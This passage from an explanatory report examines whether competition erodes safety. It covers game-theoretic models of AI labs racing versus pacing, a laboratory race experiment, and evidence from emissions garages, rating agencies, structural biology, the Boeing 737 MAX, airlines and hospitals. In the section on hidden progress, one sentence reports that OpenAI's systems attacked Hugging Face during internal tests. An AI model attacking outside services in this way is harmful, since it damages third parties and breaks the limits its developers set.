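Most established companies value next month's payoff at far more than 89 percent of this month's. However, δ also includes the chance that the race continues for another month. If a company sees a one-in-five chance each month that somebody wins the race permanently, its δ is at most 0.8, which is too low to sustain voluntary restraint if breaches stay hidden for a year.

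Restraint also fails if the companies know which round is the last. Neither can be punished later for rushing in that round, so both rush. Since they will rush in the last round whatever they do before it, they have no reason to hold back in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first.

Finally, the rival's response must leave the defector worse off than if it had held back. If the defector's head start still earns it 8 a month after the rival speeds up, δ must be at least 1/2. If it earns more than 10, patience no longer helps, because a more patient company places more value on a lasting lead.

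A grim trigger is also fragile, because a single misunderstanding starts a permanent race. A company that finds a faster way to run the same tests, for example, may seem to be testing less. Gentler rules, such as copying the rival's last move, let the companies recover if the rival returns to caution.

### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh apply this reasoning to AI. Each of two companies chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparation, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen only while the more capable company is above the threshold. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is then a constant λ.

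A company's profits grow at rate α from its own progress at full speed and shrink at rate β from its rival's. Suppose α is 30 percent a year, β is 20 percent and *g* is 0.5. If both companies race, their profits grow by α − β, or 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, they move at half speed and their profits grow by 5 percent. Pacing costs them (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 5 points of growth a year, and saves them the hazard λ. They therefore do at least as well by pacing together if

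λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.05.

The discount rate *r* affects how much is at stake but not this cutoff. With a discount rate of 15 percent a year, joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 10 times current annual profit. Joint racing is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)), or 6.7 times annual profit if the hazard λ is 10 percent a year.

### When pacing lasts and when it doesn't

The companies may race even when both prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, which is 15 percent a year in this example.

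| Hazard above the safety threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing only |

If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, a company that races does at least as well as it would under joint racing, whatever its rival does. Joint racing is also better for both companies than joint pacing, so no threat can keep them both at the slower speed. This is again a Deadlock, in which the companies are content to race. The public might still find the risk far too high, since at a hazard of 4 percent a year, a decade of racing has about a one-in-three chance of ending in disaster.

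Between the cutoffs, a company's best choice depends on what it expects from its rival. If the two are level and only one slows down, the danger doesn't fall, because it depends on whichever company is ahead. A company in the lead can remove the danger for a while by keeping to the threshold, but its rival catches up in the meantime. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that tries this earns 1.5 percent less than one that never slows down. If the rival will also slow down once it draws level, holding back is worthwhile.

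A grim trigger, in which each company paces until a rival races and then races from then on, can sustain pacing in this middle region. The threat is believable because racing is each company's best reply to a rival that races.

When the hazard is above 15 percent, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, because the hazard it avoids is larger than the 15 points of growth it gives up. Permanent racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

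Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because companies gain less by outrunning a threshold that moves quickly. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2 and 6 percent, and a hazard of 10 percent is enough to rule out permanent racing. But in Gan's model, labs respond to more safety research by racing faster, because the research makes every stage of development less dangerous, whereas in this model the hazard above the threshold stays the same.

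Restraint can also come too late. Companies already above the threshold must pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a hazard of 10 percent and the other numbers above, two evenly matched companies would accept a pause of up to about 3.2 years. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they earn more by continuing to race, even though both would have preferred to pace from the start.

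Fudenberg and Koh show that, between the two cutoffs, companies can sometimes sustain an arrangement in which they take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Their condition is that *r* + λ is less than α, which the example meets at a hazard of 10 percent, where *r* + λ is 0.25 and α is 0.30. Two companies that trust each other completely may therefore settle on a more dangerous arrangement than pacing.

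### What hidden progress does

The discussion so far assumes that each company sees its rival's speed immediately. In practice, outsiders may learn about a model only when its developer releases it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A company can race in secret during the lag, and by the time its rival sees the result and responds, the company has a lead that the rival can't close.

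Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can still last. With the same growth and discount rates as before, the results are:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

A lag of a few months matters in this example only if the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing attractive. If the hazard is higher, a secret head start is worth less because the defector expects to benefit from it for a shorter time.

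The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that an AI system poses no danger until its developer deploys it, but OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. If undeployed systems are dangerous, a secret race adds to the risk before any rival can respond. Evaluators with access to these systems could shorten that delay, as Fudenberg and Koh point out.

### Why better information can help or hurt

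Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can't see each other's progress, yet in some one-shot races they take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. These results are compatible because a company in a one-shot race can use the information only to adjust its own precautions, while in a repeated game it can also detect a rival's breach and respond. Expecting that response may keep companies from breaching the understanding.

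News of a rival's latest internal model shows both whether the rival has kept to the agreed pace and how close it is. Companies that want to keep holding back need to know that the rival is doing the same, but if they are already racing, learning how close it is may make them hurry.

Even in a repeated game, faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two companies that develop at full speed until they stop, after which they can't restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard outweighs the profit from moving ahead of an equally advanced rival. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

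If rivals are slow to learn that a company has stopped, that company falls behind while the danger continues, so racing forever can sustain itself. In the main example, the hazard is 1 a year, which means companies could expect a disaster after one year of racing. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. With a hazard of 0.6 a year, the same formula gives 7 years. Less dangerous technologies need faster detection to rule out endless racing because companies have less to gain by stopping.

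The result changes if a company suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Suppose each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at only 8 percent. With the numbers from the main example, the outcome depends on how long news of a stop takes on average:

- With more than about 28 months, the companies can both stop on an agreed date, though they may also race forever.
- Between about 7 and 28 months, they always race until disaster.
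- With less than about 7 months, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because it pays to stop first.

When detection speed is in the middle range, each company is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If detection is slower, waiting for proof adds too many months of danger, and a company willing to stop does better by stopping on the date. If detection is faster, such a company can stop first and count on a willing rival to follow soon.

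The 8 percent is so low because, in this example, disaster is nearly certain if the race continues, which makes even a poor chance of stopping it worth taking. Companies that think the danger is smaller would need to trust their rivals more before holding back.

### When the prize is close

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lead raises a company's profits, but no single achievement ends the competition. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) show in *To regulate or not* how much this matters. In their model, developers race through *W* rounds toward a large prize *B* and earn a smaller benefit *b* in each round. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones and avoid the cost of safety work. They risk a setback that wipes out their gains, with probability *p* if they are unsafe throughout. Developers tend to imitate whichever strategy has earned more.

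Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

If the prize is close, it dwarfs the benefits of each round. Two safe developers share it equally. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they get it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Safety is better for both if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or

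*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Averaged over both kinds of rival, it therefore gets three times as much from its speed as a safe developer gets from a shared prize, before allowing for setbacks. Safety spreads by imitation only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two thresholds, the developers would all be better off if all were safe, but they learn to be unsafe. From 33 to 67 percent, they face a prisoner's dilemma. From 67 to 78 percent, they face a stag hunt in which being unsafe is the better choice for a developer who doesn't know what the others will do. More competitors raise the upper threshold, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins.

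Conditional safety, where a developer starts safe and then copies its rival, doesn't help here. Against an unsafe rival, the developer loses ground in the first round, and copying the rival afterwards only keeps the gap from growing, so the rival takes the prize.

If the prize is far away, losing one round hardly matters. Han and colleagues set the prize, *B*, at 10,000 and the ordinary benefit per round, *b*, at 4. Over 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 a round, or 25 times the ordinary benefit, but over a million rounds it averages only 0.01. When the prize is distant, conditional safety works even if outsiders rarely catch unsafe developers. If monitoring is weak, it does better than unconditional safety, because a conditionally safe developer stops letting an unsafe rival profit at its expense.

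When the prize is distant and setbacks are unlikely, developers can also be so cautious that they all earn less than they could by taking more risk. Han and colleagues call the developers' average payoff "social welfare", but it leaves out customers and bystanders, so this result doesn't show that the public would gain from more risk.

Companies' beliefs about how near the prize is may therefore matter more than how near it really is. Han and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, conclude that announcing the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence could itself speed up the race and reduce safety precautions. Such an announcement may be a sincere warning, but a chief executive who says that the technology is dangerous and nearly here gives rivals a reason to hurry as well as a reason to hold back.

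Much of the disagreement over voluntary restraint is about whether one AI company can gain a permanent lead. A company that falls behind by holding back can catch up later if new generations of models keep coming and customers keep switching. But if the first company to automate its own research gains such a lead, its rivals can't punish it afterwards, so their promises to respond do little to deter it.

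### Does the leader or the laggard take more risk?

A company's position in the race also affects whether it holds back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks, or wait until they know more. In the model, their choice depends on how bitter the rivalry is and how far behind the trailing state is.

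If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't cut corners on safety unless it catches up, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard no longer has to gamble.

This refines a result from the one-shot race, where the weakest teams always take the largest risks if each team knows only its own skill. A state that is far behind but able to wait can instead stay out until its chances improve, so the most dangerous rival is one that is behind but still has a chance.

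Making the technology somewhat safer can also backfire. States that had held back from its riskiest versions may decide that these are now safe enough to deploy, which cancels part of the benefit or even increases overall risk.

The model describes states that seek a strategic advantage over each other. Companies usually have less to fear from a rival's success, since a company that loses the lead can still sell a cheaper AI model or serve its competitor's customers. But a company that has borrowed heavily and expects to fail unless it regains the lead may behave much like the model's hostile laggard.

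Laggards may also agree to hold back if they get something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two falls within certain ranges.

### What people do in a laboratory race

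These models assume that companies follow their interests, or at least copy others who do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people actually behave by having them play the game of safe and unsafe development. They recruited participants online and paired them anonymously, with each person playing a company. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

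A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's previous choice, position and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

A player who won the race or tied for first place could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

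Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and 64 percent of the time in a 10 percent group that the researchers added later.

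The lack of a difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups is striking because the stakes were quite different. In the 90 percent group, a player who chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time and won had about an even chance of losing everything. Two players who always chose safe development would have split the prize without that risk.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people tended to follow their rival, which is how a race to the bottom would spread. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, in a regression that controlled for position and the player's own last move.

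But some pairs may have been more reckless than others, in which case one player's unsafe choices would predict the other's even if neither was responding to the other. In a different regression that gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in the comparable model without one, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step they were behind, but this result was statistically significant only when the regression also included the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, those further ahead tended to be more likely to make another.

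In the experiment, players could see every move their rival made and still chose unsafe development more than half the time. That is roughly what Han and colleagues would predict for a race whose prize is near. Spread over an expected nine rounds, the 100-point prize comes to about 11 points a round, far more than the 2.4 a player could earn from any single choice. The players also had no way to talk, make promises or agree on a pace, and they met only once.

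A laboratory game like this can test whether a proposed mechanism appears at all when real people face the incentives in a model. It can also vary one condition at a time, which nobody can do with AI companies. If people ignored their rivals even in a simple setting, reciprocity would be less likely to explain much in a complicated one.

The experiment can't show how often AI companies cut their safety work or how large a risk they would accept. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, while a company's decision passes through managers, engineers, lawyers and investors, some of whom may object. A company also has a reputation to protect and will face the same rivals again next year. On the other hand, the players could hurt only themselves with a setback, while an AI company's accident can harm people who had no part in the race. The experiment doesn't show how much weight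 the company's managers would give to those people.

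## Where has competition worn down standards in other trades?

Outside the laboratory, researchers have measured how standards changed in several trades as competition grew. The main difficulty is that places or industries with many competitors also differ from others in ways unrelated to competition. A convincing study therefore needs a comparison group that competition should not affect.

Competition can lower standards when customers want a lax supplier. For example, a driver whose car would fail an honest emissions test wants a lenient tester. Competition can also lower standards when the reward goes to whoever finishes first, even if everyone would prefer better work. AI companies face both pressures, but in different parts of their business.

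### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can still attract customers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more to a garage than the test fee.

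*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for each car's make, model, age, mileage and area. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7 percent of cars failed, that is about one fewer failure in every 80. The first rival probably had about three times that effect.

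Crowded areas might have better mechanics or better-kept cars. To find out whether garages were cheating, Bennett and colleagues used a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a modern car's computer just before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which show "ready" again only after a good deal of driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unready, but newer cars were allowed only one, which made it much harder to cheat by erasing codes.

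| Tests | Change in pass rate per additional rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All cars | +0.09 |
| Model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Model year 2001 or newer | about 0 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |
| At garages open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| At newer garages | +0.29 |

Good mechanics would be unlikely to stop making a difference at model year 2001, so this is strong evidence of cheating. The result for luxury cars is also consistent with cheating, because their owners were less likely to switch garages.

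Another comparison uses 442 garages that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour, a much larger change than the rise at other garages. Those in crowded areas probably differ from the rest in some other way, so this comparison is less convincing than the one using model years.

New garages responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did, and Bennett and colleagues write that new garages lead the race to the bottom. But new garages with no rivals passed almost one percentage point fewer cars than established garages did. By these estimates, a new garage needed more than four nearby rivals to become more lenient than an established one, and the average garage had 1.6. Competition also reduced the number of the strictest garages more clearly than it increased the number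 of very lenient ones.

The estimates imply that local competition led garages to pass at least 39,000 cars over the four years that would otherwise have failed. That is few compared with 28 million tests, but the dirtiest 5 percent of cars produce about half of all car emissions. Garages passed these cars even though the state audited every garage at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences that year. Because garages choose where to open, Bennett and colleagues do not call the overall link definitively causal.

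### Rating agencies and the companies that pay them

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors can read it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Its average share rose from 17 percent in 1995–2000 to 42 percent in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in one large group of transport companies.

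Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. They allowed for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies' ratings were higher by the equivalent of raising one company in five by one step, such as from A− to A. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn also allowed for each company's finances and lasting characteristics.

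The ratings became less informative too. Companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with safer "investment-grade" ratings where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large. These ratios don't adjust for other differences between companies, and the data contain fewer than 200 defaults. With controls for finances, industry and year, the ratings still lost almost two thirds of their power to predict default.

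Becker and Milbourn think the older agencies' standards probably slipped because they had less future profit to protect once they had to share the market. This explanation fits Klein and Leffler's account of reputation. They think it less likely that borrowers were shopping around for the best rating, since Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the borrower pays for a rating, and a company therefore can't escape a bad rating by going to Fitch. Reputation also works slowly for ratings, because many bonds mature ten or twenty years after they are first rated.

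Bae, Kang and Wang dispute the finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved industry characteristics. For example, if Fitch grew fastest in industries that were becoming safer in ways the accounts don't show, ratings would have risen there even if no agency had relaxed its standards.

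Becker and Milbourn had tried to address this kind of problem by predicting Fitch's later share using only its share in 1995. The estimated effect grew, but they warn against reading much into its size. HKUST (2023) describes a later study of companies in many countries, in which global agencies inflated their ratings after losing market power. On balance, the evidence points to a harmful effect, but it is weaker than the evidence from the garages.

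Competition can have good effects on people who sell opinions, and Becker and Milbourn cite research that found this among stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and the forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Rating agencies, by contrast, get their money from the companies they rate and may not learn of a mistake for years.

### Lenders with less to lose

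Borrowers want their mortgages approved, but lenders normally have reason to be careful because they lose money if a borrower can't repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, however, many American lenders sold their mortgages to investors, who then bore much of the risk.

Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, compared how often lenders in different parts of the United States turned applicants down. Standards fell further where lending had grown faster and where lenders sold more of their mortgages. Established lenders also relaxed their standards when large new lenders entered their area. But the new lenders may have chosen areas where a boom was already under way, so their entry is a less clean test of competition's effect than the change in rules for cars built from 2001. Competition explains only part of the decline, because rising house prices and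 the sale of loans also mattered.

Competition might make a lender reckless even with its own money. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks had long been cautious because limits on competition made their licences valuable. A bank that failed would lose years of comfortable profits. As competition reduced those profits, owners had less to lose from a gamble, while government insurance gave most depositors little reason to worry. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

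Keeley's mechanism depends on an owner who keeps the gains from a risk and can leave much of the loss to someone else, not on a customer who wants lax standards. An AI company whose assets are small compared with the harm it could cause is in a similar position, and thin profits would strengthen its incentive to take risks.

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which other scientists use to understand diseases and design drugs. Structural biologists gain nothing from a poor result in itself, but the first team to publish gets more of the credit, so a team that takes longer to improve its work risks losing credit to a rival.

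Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether this risk lowers quality. Their data come from a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures, such as the finest detail the experiment could detect. They used facts known before the work began, including the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They called a structure "high-potential" if its predicted citations were at the 90th percentile and "low-potential" if they were at the 10th.

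University and company teams were over 60 percent more likely to be in a race when they worked on a high-potential protein structure. They finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. But the quality might have been lower because important proteins are harder to work out.

Publicly funded consortia provide a comparison because they have much less reason to fear losing a race. Their mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If important proteins are harder to work with, the consortia should have trouble with them too. The table, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates, shows how each group's work changed between low- and high-potential structures.

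| | Time from data to finished structure | Quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and companies | 2.5 months shorter | −0.65 |
| Public consortia | 1.8 months longer | −0.26 |
| Difference | 4.3 months | −0.39 |

Hill and Stein use this difference as their preferred estimate of how much competition lowered quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.39 standard deviations takes a structure from the middle of the ranking to about the 35th percentile. They consider the estimate conservative because the consortia may also care a little about being first. On the least important proteins, where researchers had little reason to race, the two groups did work of similar quality.

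The consortia were also faster overall, by more than a year on average, because they usually released a structure without waiting to write a paper. Speed therefore doesn't always lower quality. The damage came from cutting short work that would have improved the result.

Hill and Stein then ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project that another team was almost certainly working on, and others to imagine one with almost no chance of a rival. Those who imagined a rival planned to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. Their score for six kinds of checking, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower than the others' score.

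Much of the time saved may therefore have come from working harder or attempting less, though scientists may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks. The 8,237 researchers in structural biology and other fields who answered gave broadly similar responses, but Hill and Stein had contacted nearly 100,000.

Even a moderate reward for being first can make people hurry. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Winners received more of the attention, but not all of it. Fear of rivals also seems widespread. The biologists in the experiment put the chance that another team was working on a very similar project at 57 percent for a less important project and 72 percent for a more important one. Only about 8 percent of the university and company structures had been in a race that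 Hill and Stein could identify. The biologists' estimates and the 8 percent figure measure somewhat different things, and some losing teams may have left no trace, but the gap is large.

Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at roughly $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. In their example, one team rushes a structure in six months and another spends a year improving it, although the first team could have reached the same quality in a year.

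### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling short-haul aircraft. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. After American Airlines, a loyal customer, agreed to buy from Airbus as well, Boeing instead decided in 2011 to put larger engines on its existing 737. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

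The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that competition with the A320neo had put the programme under great financial pressure. Boeing, whose rival had a head start, tried hard to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Its customers also wanted less pilot training, so Boeing wanted to spare them the expense of simulator sessions. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary.

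Competition helps explain why Boeing updated an old design, rushed the work and resisted new training, but it doesn't explain the accidents by itself. The 737 already carried a second sensor of the same kind, so a lack of time doesn't obviously explain why Boeing used only one. The committee also blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, its concealment of information, and weak oversight by a regulator that had delegated much of its work to Boeing employees. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and gaps in maintenance records.

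Nobody can calculate how much competition added to the risk, because there is no comparison case in which Boeing developed the same aircraft without a rival. Airbus competed in the same market, and its A320neo had no comparable pair of accidents. The case shows how commercial pressure can influence an engineering decision, but not how often it does.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies differ from emissions-testing garages in that most of their customers want the product to work, while a driver with a polluting car wants the test to miss the problem. The comparison is closer for safeguards that protect people other than the customer, since customers annoyed by a company's filters can leave. Better information wouldn't help here, because it would make it easier for customers to find a lax supplier.

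The parallel would be even closer if AI companies chose and paid the firms that certify their models. A certifier with many rivals might then lose a client by being strict. The evidence from garages suggests that such a certifier would be most lenient on tests that are easy to manipulate. It also suggests that a tighter test can help a great deal, since competition had almost no measurable effect on results for cars built from 2001.

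Structural biology is the closest parallel to the race to release a new model. Hill and Stein would expect their result to hold in other fields where competitors agree on which projects are valuable, losing carries a real penalty, and less time means lower quality. Frontier labs clearly meet the first condition, since they all pursue more capable general-purpose models. The penalty for coming second is harder to judge, because customers switch easily but a research lead may last. Less time reduces safety only when the safety work can't be done alongside development, such as testing the finished model.

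AI labs are also like research teams in that they know little about their rivals' progress. If scientists overestimate the competition, managers at AI companies may too, and they would then hurry more than the actual competition requires.

AI differs from structural biology in the consequences of a mistake. A poor protein structure mainly wastes money and time, and it can sit in an archive until somebody improves it, but a model with a dangerous flaw may harm people before its developer can correct it, as the 737 MAX did. Aircraft are therefore a better comparison for the potential harm, although an aircraft, unlike an AI model, takes years to develop and needs a regulator's approval before it carries passengers.

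Competition doesn't make low standards inevitable, even when they are profitable. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) models which kinds of misconduct can survive in a competitive market. In the model, markets with many small companies are not vulnerable to misconduct if the companies respond to new competitors by specializing, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response. Frontier labs are few and large, so the result applies to them only loosely. But an AI company that specializes in serving hospitals, for instance, may have less reason to match a careless rival's release date than one that sells a general-purpose assistant.

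## Where have standards held under competition, and what made the difference?

When Congress ended federal control of US airline fares and routes in 1978, many people feared that airlines would cut spending on safety to compete on price. Critics raised the same fear when governments later increased competition between hospitals and between nuclear power plants. The feared decline didn't happen in most of these cases, but it did in English hospitals in the 1990s.

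### Airlines after deregulation

*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that accidents per million flights fell by 54 percent between the decade before airline deregulation and the decade after it. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent, more than accidents in general. If airlines had been skimping on maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents.

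Airline accident rates had been falling since the 1950s and stayed close to that trend after deregulation in 1978, so the later decline doesn't show that competition made flying safer. Competition may have had no effect on safety, or an effect too small to detect alongside the improvements in aircraft and air traffic control.

Financial pressure did seem to affect safety at individual airlines. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and tested whether a low operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in one year predicted more accidents in the next. It controlled for flight length, experience, route type and year, and found that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead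 of 3.42.

This estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, the estimate became larger and more precise. That makes it less likely that the result is explained by some airlines having managers who are better at both making money and avoiding accidents.

The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. The regulator may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or those airlines may have found it easier to borrow in a bad year.

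Reports of less serious hazards, such as near misses, show the same pattern for small and medium-sized airlines, but among the largest airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents. Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, so many reports can reflect honesty as well as danger. Ranking AI companies by the incidents they disclose will have the same problem.

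According to Brigham Young University, however, a later study by its researcher Madsen found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. The study covered 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. An airline just short of its target may be the most tempted to save a little on safety. If so, a company doesn't have to be in financial trouble to cut corners.

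Most studies that count all accidents, which are far more common than fatal ones, find that airlines that entered after deregulation did no worse than established ones. The new airlines did have a higher risk of death per flight in 1979–86, at 1 in 870,000 compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But the new airlines' rate reflects only three accidents with passenger deaths, each at a different one of the 19 new airlines.

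### Why airlines stayed safe

Regulation seems to have done more than passengers to maintain airline safety. An airline needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to carry passengers, and the FAA's safety rules stayed in place when fares were deregulated. Passengers had little influence, since they rarely avoid an airline for long after a crash, and Savage notes that airlines hardly ever compete openly on safety.

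The best evidence comes from small commuter airlines. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for them, requiring better-qualified pilots, more training and maintenance, and a minimum list of equipment. Passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement came in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed.

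Regulators can also make a failure expensive when customers don't. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10 percent in four days, then by another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Shares in other airlines that flew DC-10s lost 2.9 percent on news of the grounding, while shares in airlines without DC-10s lost nothing. When another DC-10 crashed in 1989, the FAA didn't ground the fleet, and McDonnell Douglas shares moved with the rest of the market.

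Estimates of the total loss in 1979 vary widely because part of the fall reversed when investigators began to suspect bad maintenance. Rose thinks investors may have been reacting more to the FAA's intervention than to any damage to the manufacturer's reputation.

### Hospitals that compete on price, and hospitals that can't

Patients know how long they waited for an operation, but they usually don't know whether another hospital would have done it better. England has tried hospital competition twice, with different rules about price each time.

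In 1991 the British government had health authorities buy care from hospitals that competed for their contracts. The two sides negotiated prices, and buyers had little information about quality. *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compared areas with more and less competition as the policy was introduced and then withdrawn between 1991 and 1999. Competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths after heart attacks, which the paper used to measure quality.

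The timing supports the idea that competition was the cause. In their earlier working paper, *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) found that the gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology. The government didn't publish these death rates until 1999, so buyers could not have used them to choose a hospital.

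Beginning in 2002, a new government built a second market in which it set the prices. From 2006, patients who needed planned treatment had to be offered a choice of at least four hospitals, and a website soon gave them figures on waiting times, infections and deaths. The most successful hospitals could also keep any surplus they earned, which hospitals in the first market could not.

Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals before and after patients got this choice. Survival after heart attacks was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). Hospitals facing more competition didn't spend measurably more.

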